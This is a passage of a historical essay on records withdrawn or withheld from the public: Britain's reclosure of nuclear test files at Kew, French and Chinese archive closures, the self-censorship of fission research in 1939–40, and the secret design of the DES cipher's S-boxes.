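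Almost nine-tenths of the files reopened without an in-depth review. Their titles and dates were already in the catalogue, so the ministry could have done much of the sorting before it closed anything. Closing everything at once did, however, stop anyone from copying a doubtful file during the sorting, and it hid which files had caused the alarm. The CIA had withdrawn harmless papers in the United States to hide which ones had caused concern, but there is no evidence that the British ministry had the same motive.

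### How many files did the ministry close?

Murrison put the total at about 74,000 files, and most of the progress figures fit that total. If about 9,000 files were left for stage 5, the earlier stages must have cleared about 65,000, so the 67,000 announced in November 2021 was probably about 2,000 too high. That would also explain why the reported number of cleared files had fallen by January 2024, even though the ministry had released another 1,300 in the meantime.

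The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy gave a higher figure. When asked for the titles of the withdrawn records, it replied that it could not list them all because there were "in excess of 80,000" (Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers). It did not explain how it had counted them. It may have made a rough early estimate, or included records that the ministry had retained and never sent to Kew.

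The two departments may also have counted different things. Kew's catalogue lists "pieces", usually whole files, and a piece can contain several "items". According to the National Archives, about 18,400 AB and ES items closed in 2019 were still under review in November 2023, when the ministry had at most about 9,000 files left to clear. Delays in updating the catalogue could explain some of that gap, but the choice of unit can evidently change the total by much more than 6,000. No official appears to have reconciled the two totals.

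### Checking the ES 1 series from the catalogue

An outsider can search one part of the collection, the series ES 1, using the catalogue alone. The National Archives' *List of Closed ES Records at TNA* (2024) explains how to repeat the search its staff ran. The user enters "ES 1", limits the results to records held at Kew and created by the Atomic Weapons Establishment, and ticks both "Open" and "Closed".

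The search returned 648 records. By the end of April 2024 the ministry had cleared 421 of them (65%) and was still reviewing the other 227. By that May it had released about 92% of the whole collection, so the overall figure overstated how much of this series had been released. Kew never physically held ten of the 648 records, because they had been destroyed before the transfer.

Kew said the whole series had 1,751 records. The ministry had retained 1,003, and adding the 648 brings the total to 1,651. Kew did not account for the other 100, and there seems to be no public explanation. Because the gap is exactly 100, a mistake in one digit is more likely than a hidden third group of files.

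The catalogue shows only a record's present status. Staff delete the "under review" marking after a review, and Kew's computer system keeps no history of it. An outsider who wants to find out which files have closed or reopened has to save dated copies of the search results and compare them. Replies to freedom of information requests provide some useful starting points. Kew released *List of AB ES records*, a spreadsheet giving the reference, name and access status of every AB and ES record. *ES series at TNA* (2022) lists the 952 ES records that the ministry had cleared by that December.

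Such a comparison can't show what the reviewers found in a file, but it might show that they removed pages, if Kew catalogued those pages separately. Kew had done this for three extracts from ES 1 that it closed before 2018 to protect personal information.

### What historians and veterans lost

Elizabeth Tynan, a historian of the British tests in Australia who was working at Kew in late 2019, told Roff that the open-ended withdrawal was "perplexing and rather sinister". Roff accepted that some of the technical data might help a country or terrorist group build a bomb. But the files had been available for decades, and historians needed them to work out how much radioactive contamination the tests had left in Australia.

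Men who served at the tests had a more personal interest in the files, since some had sought compensation for radiation exposure. When one veteran objected to being called vexatious, the ministry replied that the word came from the act and that requests like his might overburden the security review. Ceri McDade of the British Nuclear Test Veterans Association published the letter in *Vexatious Correspondence* (McDade, 2022).

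Veterans suspected that the withdrawal was linked to their claims. Murrison denied this and said that the reviewers were prioritising records of the tests. Even so, some of those records stayed closed for years. A requester asked the National Archives about ES 1/646, which contains reports on Royal Air Force flights during Grapple Z, a series of British nuclear tests in the Pacific in 1958. The file had opened in July 1995, but the ministry had held it since June 2019, according to the archives' *File reference ES 1/646* (2024), and still had it in October 2024.

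Only three members of the public and three staff had viewed ES 1/646 in its more than 23 years on open access. Matthew Aid could prove which documents were missing from the American archives because he had photocopied them years earlier. There may be no such copy of ES 1/646, since so few people had seen it.

Veterans have gained access to other records since then. In 2023, freedom of information requests produced the titles of 151 records that the Atomic Weapons Establishment had found by searching a database called Merlin for "blood" and "urine". Murrison published the records themselves in May 2024. A separate government search for records on blood and urine testing had covered more than 43,000 files by June 2025, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). In April 2026, a later defense minister reported that the search was nearly finished and that more than 19,300 Merlin records were open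 at Kew (Sandher-Jones (2026), in *Veterans*).

### The Reclosure Panel

Kew has a regular procedure for closing open records, run by a committee of its staff called the Reclosure Panel, but the nuclear files did not go through it. The ministry took over the decisions on when to reopen them. The procedure could hardly have handled 74,000 files anyway, since the panel agreed on only 56 records in 2018.

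Under the National Archives' *Reclosure Policy*, anyone, including a department or a member of the public, can ask for a record to be closed. Staff ask what the sensitive information is and whether it is already public. They may mark the record "access under review" while they read it. The panel then decides whether to close the record, delete parts of it or reopen it, and must consider deletions before closing the whole file. A closure needs an exemption under the Freedom of Information Act and an end date, and both appear in the catalogue.

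The panel publishes its minutes, and those for October 2, 2025 (National Archives, *Reclosure Panel*, 2025) show members questioning some of the proposals. Earlier that year an outside party, probably a department, had insisted on closing a Treasury file completely to protect international relations. The panel had a copy of the file sent to that party for another look, and the party then agreed to release it with some deletions. The panel also received a list of 28 records that staff were reopening because they had found nothing sensitive in them.

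The procedure has its own weaknesses. The historian Alison McClean found that members of the public prompted only six of the 470 reclosures in 2023, and a government department prompted one. Kew's own staff made most of the requests. In one case, staff closed records of a 1935 criminal trial to protect the defendant's child, who had died 16 years earlier (McClean, in *Access under review*).

McClean also objected that nobody outside Kew checked the panel's work. Under the current policy, an independent advisory council receives summaries of closures for which officials must weigh the public interest. Other closures go only to Kew's deputy chief executive. The person who requested a closure can appeal if the panel refuses it, but a reader who objects to a closure has to file a freedom of information request.

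To reduce a backlog, staff began in 2023 to check some groups of files by sampling instead of reading each one. They fully closed 440 of the 481 records they handled this way. The National Archives acknowledged in *Macro-review for reclosure* (2026) that later requests showed several of the closed files could have been open at least in part.

Kew published that account in May 2026, a month after it lost an appeal over its internal papers on several reclosed files. In *The National Archives v The Information Commissioner* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal ordered it to disclose the papers, which mentioned two internal projects on reclosure. Kew had argued that its staff needed privacy to give frank advice. The judges concluded that it also appeared to want to keep the projects' existence from the public. They did not name the projects in the published ruling, but the sampling exercise may have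 been one of them.

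## Reclosed archives in France and China

The British tribunal's ruling against Kew concerned only internal papers about reclosed files. In France, archivists and historians went to court over access to the records themselves and won in July 2021. Historians of China lost access to about nine-tenths of the Foreign Ministry's open files in 2012 and 2013, and no law clearly entitled them to regain it.

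### Old secrets with the stamp still on

French law opens most government records after a fixed number of years. Since 2008, anyone may read a document containing defense secrets once it is 50 years old. The wait is 100 years if disclosure could endanger someone the document names or makes easy to identify. Information that would help someone design, make, use or locate nuclear, biological or chemical weapons stays closed forever.

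In November 2011 the French Prime Minister began requiring officials to declassify each document with a secrecy stamp before an archive could show it to anyone, even if its 50-year closure period had ended. The requirement was in Article 63 of IGI 1300, a government-wide instruction on defense secrecy.

Archives did not apply the article strictly at first, so historians went on reading and citing stamped papers dating from 1940 to 1970. Around the beginning of 2020, the Prime Minister's secretariat for defense and national security began to insist on it. The American Historical Association (2020) protested that officials had reinterpreted article 63 against past practice, making some well-known sources "practically inaccessible, even to professional researchers". The association had written to President Macron that February and was still waiting for a reply in November.

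Strict enforcement left archivists subject to two conflicting laws. The heritage code opened a stamped document from the 1950s to everyone. But under the penal code, a custodian who shows a classified document to an unauthorized person risks seven years in prison and a €100,000 fine, or three years and €45,000 if the disclosure was careless. Once officials insisted that stamped documents were still classified, few archivists would have wanted to test which law prevailed.

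An official had to decide to declassify a document, and staff then had to mark the paper itself, whatever its age or sensitivity, according to *Séance du 21 septembre 2021* (2021), the minutes of the Conseil supérieur des archives, France's advisory council on archives. A folder of army papers can hold many stamped sheets, so staff had to go through it page by page. The work fell most heavily on the central state archives. Opponents of the rule, IGI 1300, complained that it set no deadline for this work, so a reader could not know whether a file would be ready in a month or only after a doctoral grant had run out.

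The restriction was not hidden. Readers knew which rule stood in their way and who had issued it, and could therefore challenge it.

### The ruling of July 2, 2021

In June 2020, three associations and several dozen individuals asked the Prime Minister to repeal article 63. Two represented archivists and university historians. The third was named after Josette Audin and her husband Maurice, a mathematician who disappeared in French army custody in Algiers in 1957. The Prime Minister did not reply, which the law treats as a refusal, and in September they sued in the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. That November, the government issued a new version of IGI 1300 with the same requirement in article 7.6.1, and they challenged that too.

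They argued that only Parliament could add a condition to the right of access, that the rule gave officials unlimited discretion, and that it violated the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man and the European Convention on Human Rights. The Prime Minister denied all of this and warned that immediate annulment would do excessive harm to the public interest.

The Conseil d'État decided *Association des archivistes français et autres* (2021) on the wording of the heritage code. The code opens these records "as of right" after 50 or 100 years, whether or not anyone has declassified them, so the court held that the Prime Minister could not make access depend on declassification. It annulled article 7.6.1, which had taken effect the day before the ruling, and did not need to rule on the arguments about fundamental rights.

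The French ruling established that a record could be open to the public while still formally classified, whereas in the United States a declassified record may still be closed.

The decision rested on the wording of a statute, so Parliament could undo it by amending the statute. A bill on access to defense archives was already under discussion, according to *Access to “classified defence” archives must be possible with no prior procedures*, the Conseil d'État's English summary of its decision.

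### The law of July 30, 2021

Four weeks later the bill became law, as one article of an act on terrorism and intelligence. It ended the conflict between the two codes. Classification now lapses automatically on the day a document becomes open as of right. Police investigations and court files lose their classification after 50 years, though they stay closed for 75. The government can therefore more easily open whole groups of these files early, as it had already done for records on people who disappeared in the Algerian War.

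Jean-Charles Bédague, a senior official in the national archives service, told the advisory council that the law had opened hundreds of thousands of documents. Céline Guyon, the president of the archivists' association that had sued, objected that the court had already opened them. She considered it more important that the law let agencies keep some records closed for longer than 50 years.

| Records that can stay closed after 50 years | When the closure ends |
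|---|---|
| Plans of military installations, nuclear facilities and similar sites | When the site goes out of use |
| Technical design and use of military equipment | When the forces stop using it |
| Operational procedures and technical capabilities of certain intelligence services | When they lose their operational value |
| Organization, use and protection of the nuclear deterrent | When the information loses its operational value |

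Some of these closures are easy to defend. A nuclear power plant can run for more than 50 years, and archivists had been uneasy about giving its plans to anyone who asked. The intelligence category caused more concern in Parliament. Bédague said it covered methods, not results, so a report of what an informer had said would open on time. In his view, the surveillance and interrogation methods of the Algerian War had lost their value long ago, but instructions for making explosives from shop-bought products had not.

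Guyon objected mainly to how the closures end. Archivists used to be able to use the date written on a record to work out when it would open. For these four categories, the agency that produced the record can now decide when the information has lost its value, and the law sets no final date. American agencies can also keep exempt records closed for decades, but they must justify the exemption again at 50 and 75 years.

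Readers did receive some protection. They can request early access and challenge a refusal before a judge who is allowed to see the document. The Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, ruled that an agency cannot keep a document closed for longer unless it would reveal something previously unknown.

The law does not close documents over 50 years old that officials had never classified or had formally declassified. Bédague said the aim was to avoid closing anything already accessible. But this exemption doesn't seem to cover papers that archivists had shown to readers before 2020 with the classification stamp still on. An archive could close such a paper again if it fell into one of the four categories, though the Constitutional Council's condition should protect access to information that a historian has already published.

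### The Foreign Ministry Archive in Beijing

China's 1987 Archives Law also set a time limit, but a much weaker one. State records "shall in general be open" after 30 years, while those involving "the security or vital interests of the State", or otherwise unsuitable for the public, could stay closed longer. China introduced freedom of information rules in 2008, but Kraus (2016), in *Researching the History of the People's Republic of China*, found it unclear how researchers could use them. A deputy director at a district archive in Shanghai told Kraus that a file declassified now might not be declassified a year later.

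For several years China's Foreign Ministry gave more access to its archive than the law required. It began opening its diplomatic files in stages in 2004. *Archival opening at PRC Foreign Ministry Archive Highlighted in Mumbai's Business Standard*, an Indian newspaper article reposted by the Wilson Center, reports more than 40,000 declassified items and criticizes India for being less open. By 2008 about 80,000 items had been declassified, covering 1949 to 1965. Kraus (2013) notes in *Research in China Lesson #1* that the archive, unusually for China, treated foreigners and citizens alike.

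Amy King, researching China's relations with Japan, heard that people queued from five in the morning for a desk. In *Navigating China's archives*, an article for the Asian Studies Association of Australia, she described how the archive gradually restricted copying. In 2008 she could print pages for five yuan each. By 2010 the archive had banned printing of embassy reports, records of talks and anything signed by leaders such as Mao Zedong, a ban that covered about 80% of the holdings. It later banned all copying.

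China's Foreign Ministry archive closed abruptly in late 2012. When it reopened in spring 2013, only about 8,000 files were left in the reading-room database. The secret embassy messages and the records of talks between leaders were gone, and most of what remained was congratulatory telegrams for holidays, birthdays and anniversaries. In Boehler's *China's Foreign Ministry curtails access to declassified historic archives*, a historian who would not be named for fear of losing further access called the remaining files "basically useless". By May 2014 the archive had closed again, and it did not reopen until about December 2016.

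Kraus calls the withdrawal reclassification. It is not publicly known whether officials formally classified the files again or simply removed them from the database.

### "System malfunction"

In 2013 the reading-room staff blamed the database for the missing files. In 2014 a sign on the archive's door gave a "system malfunction" as the reason, and an archivist said the same when Cunningham asked for comment for *Denying Historians* (2014). Kraus knew of no official explanation. Nasser and Foreman wrote in *The Chinese Archive* (2023) that the archive had cited national security, but quoted no announcement.

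The files that remained available make a malfunction hard to believe. Kazushi Minami, a historian at Osaka University, visited in July 2017 and reported in the Wilson Center's *China's Foreign Ministry Archive* that almost all of them came from two of the ministry's divisions, protocol and international organizations. A technical fault would be unlikely to remove records of the talks held on state visits but leave records of the arrangements. Officials probably closed the other divisions' files wholesale, which would have saved them from reading each one.

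Many researchers blamed the closure on a leak. In late December 2012 the Japanese news agency Jiji Press published a Chinese government document from 1950 about the islands that Japan calls Senkaku and China calls Diaoyu. The document used the Japanese name and treated the islands as part of Japan's Ryukyu chain, which undermined China's claim to them. The leak could explain why officials acted so suddenly. But the archive closed in late 2012, so officials had only days to react unless they knew of the leak before the story appeared. A leak about a few islands also doesn't explain why they withdrew files on China's relations with the rest of the world.

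Other researchers pointed to Xi Jinping, who became leader of the Communist Party in November 2012 and soon tightened control over the media and civil society. Yet the Foreign Ministry had begun restricting copies at least two years earlier, and historians told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that most local archives had also been restricting access since 2010. The leak may have prompted officials to complete restrictions that were already under way.

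Politics influenced what other archives opened. In July 2014, two months after the Foreign Ministry's archive closed for the second time, the Jilin provincial archives released 450 documents on Japanese wartime atrocities. The national archives administration was also posting the confessions of Japanese war criminals online.

### Measuring what had gone

In Beijing, unlike at Kew, the catalogue entries disappeared along with the files. The archive had shown its files only on computer screens, so readers could not notice gaps in boxes either. Nasser and Foreman pointed out that a newcomer could not know that anything was missing. In Pozen's terms, the same secret was shallow for people who had used the archive before 2012 and deep for those who came later.

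The first estimates therefore depended on former users, who remembered roughly how much had been available and what kinds of documents. The 90% figure comes from their estimates, but they did not all use the same unit. Kraus counted folders, while Boehler's historian spoke of documents.

Comparing old and new search results gave a more precise measure. In 2013 the historian Arunabh Ghosh recorded how many items the database returned for certain keywords, and Minami repeated the searches in 2017. He found 600 items for the Soviet Union, 476 for India, 74 for the United States, 36 for Japan and 24 for Taiwan. Each total was slightly lower than Ghosh's, so the archive had apparently withdrawn more files since 2013. But the counts don't show which files are missing, and both historians made them after the main withdrawal.

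Books and articles can identify individual files because historians cite them by number. A footnote from 2011 is evidence that its author could read a particular file that year. Kraus worried that other scholars cannot check such footnotes now that the files are closed. He found a similar case at the Shanghai Municipal Archives, which had withdrawn a document that a Chinese publisher had printed in full in 2003.

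A copy is better evidence than a citation because it preserves the contents. Few people had one because of the ban on printing. King copied out the most important documents by hand, which was enough for her to write a book, but a sceptic would have to trust her transcription. Matthew Aid, by contrast, could show anyone his photocopies of the missing American records. Kraus urged colleagues to share whatever copies they had, and complained that some instead advertised how many inaccessible sources their books cited.

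The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, put some Chinese diplomatic papers online. Its *Accessions to the Digital Archive* lists two added on April 24, 2014, after the main withdrawal in Beijing. One records a 1963 conversation between the Chinese and Burmese ambassadors, and the other is a Foreign Ministry summary of conditions in Burma, with plans for 1964.

Copies abroad can be at risk too. In 2025 an executive order cut off the Wilson Center's funding (Kramer, Nuti and colleagues, 2025, *A Roundtable on the Cold War International History Project*). The center's collection survived and is now at the University of Maryland (University of Maryland, *Cold War International History Project*).

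Historians can also use the records of governments that China dealt with. Ghosh and Urbansky's *Introduction* (2017) describes how scholars have used Russian and Eastern European archives to reinterpret Chinese foreign policy. An East German note of a meeting with Mao may replace the missing Chinese one, but it cannot show whether Beijing ever opened its own version. Kraus also found that the two sides' notes of the same conversation often differed in revealing ways.

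### Access since 2017

Minami was almost alone in the reading room. When he searched for words that seemed unrelated to his stated project, an archivist came over to ask whether his topic had changed. He did not dare look up the Cultural Revolution.

*Archival Research in China* (Balazs 2020) describes a better experience in 2019. Balazs registered easily with a letter from a Chinese institution, and the archivists approved every file he requested. He still had to copy everything by hand, in a room that opened for five hours a day from Monday to Thursday and two and a half on Friday. Most of the files came from the Protocol Department. He concluded that research in Chinese archives was "not as bad" as outsiders often claimed. However, he could request only files still in the catalogue, so his approval rate is little evidence about access to the files that had disappeared from it.

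In 2023 Nasser and Foreman reported that the archive had opened only intermittently since 2014, to government-approved researchers, and that it had not restored any of the withdrawn files. Sheng Zhang, whose study of China's policy toward Palestine was published in 2025, did not try to use the archive because he expected access to be very difficult and costly. There seems to be no later report of the files reopening.

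Elsewhere in China, archives are opening some records while closing others. A researcher told Nasser and Foreman that the Beijing Municipal Archives released new files almost every other week, and many archives were opening material from the 1970s onward. But Nasser and Foreman found that files they could read at the Beijing Municipal Archives in 2018 were unavailable in 2023, a loss that someone checking only the size of the collection could have missed.

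## Withheld research that outsiders inferred: nuclear fission and the DES cipher

Outsiders have detected at least two secrets that researchers withheld from the start, with no earlier copy to compare and no withdrawal notice to find. Historians of China, by contrast, knew what had disappeared from the archives because some of them had once read it. In 1942 a Soviet physicist noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on an atomic bomb. Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers published a new way to attack ciphers and found that DES, the standard American civilian cipher designed in the 1970s, resisted it unusually well.

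### Szilard's campaign

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear explosives several years before anyone discovered fission. He had thought of the chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes an atomic nucleus and releases more neutrons, which strike other nuclei. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

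In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely. Both men wanted to be prudent, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

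On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was doing similar experiments. In reminiscences published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled saying that nobody should publish if uranium turned out to emit neutrons. The letter, as Weart summarizes it, was much more tentative. Szilard suggested that physicists should perhaps take steps to prevent publication, and said he would send a cable if they agreed on any. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French team announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

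The Columbia group had found the same thing. It sent its papers to the Physical Review, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then outvoted Fermi in favor of delaying publication, and Fermi asked the journal to hold the papers.

On March 31 their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, which would prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until the danger had passed. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted the plan could work but went along with it.

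### Joliot-Curie's refusal

The French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press in February about neutrons seen at a laboratory in Washington. Szilard answered that the result was harmless because those neutrons emerged seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Joliot-Curie cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now".

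The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), attributes Joliot-Curie's refusal to join the secrecy pact to a letter in the Physical Review, sent in before all the Americans had joined. Weart drew on the French team's recollections and found further reasons. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle and expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as he could tell, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, his team might lose funding for nuclear power. A request from Fermi might have persuaded him, but Fermi's letter, written two days after Szilard's, did not mention secrecy.

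On April 22 Nature published the team's estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, which began to support research on uranium. Szilard had persuaded almost everyone he needed, but the plan failed because one laboratory refused.

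### Breit's committee

Szilard kept asking people individually. In February 1940 he sent the Physical Review his calculations for a nuclear reactor and told the editors not to print them. He persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. That spring Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and would therefore make a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but agreed when a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked him too.

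In May, Louis Turner of Princeton showed Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner agreed to delay publication.

This informal method failed when authors did not realize that their work was dangerous. On June 15, 1940, the Physical Review printed a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reported producing neptunium, the first step toward plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

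Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already working on a more systematic arrangement through the National Research Council. Smyth dates his proposal to April 1940, Weart to around the beginning of June. Breit asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on fission.

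The government took no part in withholding the papers. When Szilard had raised the matter in April, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had also proposed extra pay for young scientists, since giving up publication could keep them from building a reputation. Breit instead promised to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and credit for the authors' public spirit. APS News (2024) describes a folder of letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to publish withheld research.

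The silence probably did the most good with carbon. Later in 1940 German scientists measured carbon's neutron absorption, got a figure that was much too high and gave up on it. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. It would at least have given the Germans a reason to repeat their measurement. But the silence also misled British researchers, who regarded carbon as an unlikely choice too.

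### Flyorov's inference

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. They reported this in the Physical Review. The discovery was of direct interest to hundreds of physicists, but according to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, the paper received no public attention.

In 1942, while serving in the army, Flyorov came across recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear topics had vanished. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to resume its own research.

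Flyorov was right, but a gap in the literature is weak evidence by itself. Soviet nuclear physicists had stopped most of their own work on fission by then because of the war. After the German invasion of June 1941, Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, spent months protecting warships from magnetic mines, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). An American who applied Flyorov's reasoning to Soviet journals in early 1942 could have inferred a bomb project that did not yet exist.

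Szilard had misread a similar clue in January 1939. He learned of a telegram to a colleague that read "Joliot's experiments secret" and assumed it referred to fission. Joliot-Curie had not yet begun his fission experiments when the colleague left Paris, and it is still unclear what the telegram was about.

Flyorov had better grounds for his conclusion. Fission was a new subject and several laboratories had been competing to publish on it, so they were unlikely to have run out of results. Kovalchuk and colleagues date the disappearance of nuclear papers to the end of 1940, a year before the United States entered the war, so American mobilization could not fully explain it. But Flyorov could not tell from the missing papers how far the Americans had got, or whether a bomb would work.

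### Did Flyorov's letter start the Soviet project?

In popular accounts the letter often plays the decisive part. The order of events makes this doubtful.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1940 | The Soviet Academy of Sciences sets up a Uranium Commission |
| February 1941 | The physicist V. A. Maslov urges the defense commissar to pursue military uses of atomic energy |
| Summer to autumn 1941 | Spies report on atomic work in Britain and the United States |
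| December 1941 | Flyorov speaks to members of the Academy about building a bomb |
| 1942 | Flyorov notices the missing papers and writes his letters |
| September 28, 1942 | The State Defense Committee orders uranium research to resume |
| April 1943 | Kurchatov's laboratory opens |

Soviet physicists had evidence besides the missing papers that fission had military uses. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, based his case on numerous recent papers, most of them published abroad. Flyorov was already arguing for a bomb before 1942, and the missing papers strengthened his case.

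Soviet leaders also had better evidence than the journals. Coldspur's *Sonia and the Quebec Agreement* reports that John Cairncross, who worked for a British minister, began passing on secret documents after Moscow sent out a questionnaire in the summer of 1941. According to Military Review, the leadership knew of British and American atomic work by that autumn at the latest. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit such intelligence with prompting the Kremlin's interest, while the Wilson Center credits both the intelligence and Stalin's own scientists.

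Flyorov therefore probably told Stalin nothing that Soviet spies had not already reported. His letter may still have helped, because the government waited about a year after the first spy reports before ordering the work to resume. Officials who suspected the intelligence was planted could now compare it with the opinion of a physicist who had never seen it. But the project would very likely have restarted without him.

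The American physicists kept their secret from the public for about five years, from mid-1940 until the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. The Soviet government learned of the wider project after little more than a year, though not necessarily the details of each withheld paper. For Flyorov, the silence turned what David Pozen would call a deep secret into a shallow one. The CIA later avoided this problem at the US National Archives by withdrawing harmless papers along with sensitive ones. Breit's committee could have done the opposite and released enough harmless papers to make the subject still look active, but although it released some, there were evidently too few.

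### A published cipher with unexplained tables

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer. The result was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The government published the entire method but not the reasons for its design.

DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks, using a secret 56-bit key. In each of 16 rounds, the cipher mixes part of the key into half of the block and feeds the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. Without these tables, simple algebra could break the cipher, so its strength depends on the 512 numbers they contain. IBM did not explain how it had chosen those numbers.

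The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had advised IBM. An encyclopedia article hosted by SolarSPELL reports that the agency helped strengthen the S-boxes but tried to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two sides settled on 56. Many people suspected that the S-boxes hid a trap door, a weakness that only the agency knew how to exploit.

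In 1976 seven researchers, including Martin Hellman, Whitfield Diffie and Ralph Merkle, examined the tables and worked out several of the rules behind them. The numbers were clearly not random, but either a trap door or a defense would have required choosing them carefully, so the researchers could not tell from the rules alone which one IBM had put in.

### How differential cryptanalysis works

IBM had designed the tables to resist a technique now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how each difference changes as it passes through the cipher.

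This works because mixing in the key leaves the difference unchanged. DES mixes in the key with an operation called XOR, which compares two bits and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they do not. For example, the difference between the messages 0101 and 0110 is 0011, because they disagree in the last two places. Mixing the key 1100 into both gives 1001 and 1010, whose difference is still 0011. Any other key would give the same difference, so the attacker can follow it without knowing the key.

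The S-boxes change the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. In the first S-box, 64 ordered pairs of inputs have the difference 110100. If the 16 possible output differences were equally common, each would occur four times, but 0010 occurs 16 times and eight of the others never occur. An attacker who guesses 0010 will therefore be right one time in four instead of one in 16.

The attacker then links such bets across the rounds and multiplies their probabilities. The best repeating pattern against DES involves three neighboring S-boxes and holds for two rounds with a probability of

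7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8,192, or about 1 in 234.

Breaking the full cipher requires the pattern to hold six times in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 234⁶, or 1 in 2⁴⁷. An attacker who collects about 2⁴⁷ encrypted messages has a good chance of finding a pair that followed the pattern all six times. Most keys could not have produced that pair's output, so the attacker can discard them and test the few that remain.

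### Rediscovery in public

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute in Israel began working on differential cryptanalysis in 1988. Their first paper on it, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1991), showed how to break an eight-round version of DES within minutes on a personal computer. Their attack was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds, but not for the full 16, where it needed about 2⁵⁸ steps.

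An improved attack, Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES*, overcame this limit.

| | Differential attack | Trying every key |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the target must encrypt for the attacker | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 2 |
| Computing steps | 2³⁷ (about 137 billion) | 2⁵⁵ (about 36,000 trillion) |

A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, but a symmetry in DES halves the search. The new attack needs about 260,000 times less computation than that search, but it was hardly usable because the attacker would have to get the victim's machine to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of chosen text. A key search needs only the attacker's own computers. Diffie and Hellman had estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day, at a cost of $5,000 per solution. The short key was therefore a greater practical danger than any flaw in the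 tables.

### Stronger than chance would allow

In their book *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) altered DES in various ways and estimated how many pairs of messages the earlier form of their attack would need.

| Version of DES | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| As published | 2⁵⁷ |
| Random S-boxes that keep one structural rule of the originals | 2⁴³ to 2⁴⁷, for over 90% of versions |
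| One of the 512 table entries changed | 2³⁷, to begin recovering the key |
| Completely random S-boxes | 2²⁰ or fewer, for 97% of versions |

The comparison with completely random tables exaggerates the designers' foresight, because much of the difference comes from a single rule that each row of a table must contain every possible output exactly once. But the designers could hardly have arrived at the real tables by luck. Most tables that followed the rule were still at least 1,000 times easier to attack, and changing one well-chosen number made the cipher about a million times weaker.

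Shortly before the book went to press, Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, told Biham and Shamir that his team had known of the technique since 1974. IBM had called it the "T attack". Coppersmith then published the design rules in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept the rules secret because publishing them would have revealed a method that worked against many ciphers, reducing the American advantage in cryptography.

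Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own design, but anyone could check one of the rules against the S-boxes, which had been public since the 1970s. That rule required the designers to make the most dangerous pattern across three neighboring S-boxes as unlikely as possible. The result was the 1 in 234 probability calculated above, for the same pattern that Biham and Shamir later used.

### Sixteen years of silence

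The technique stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years, from 1974 to 1990. The design rules stayed secret for 20.

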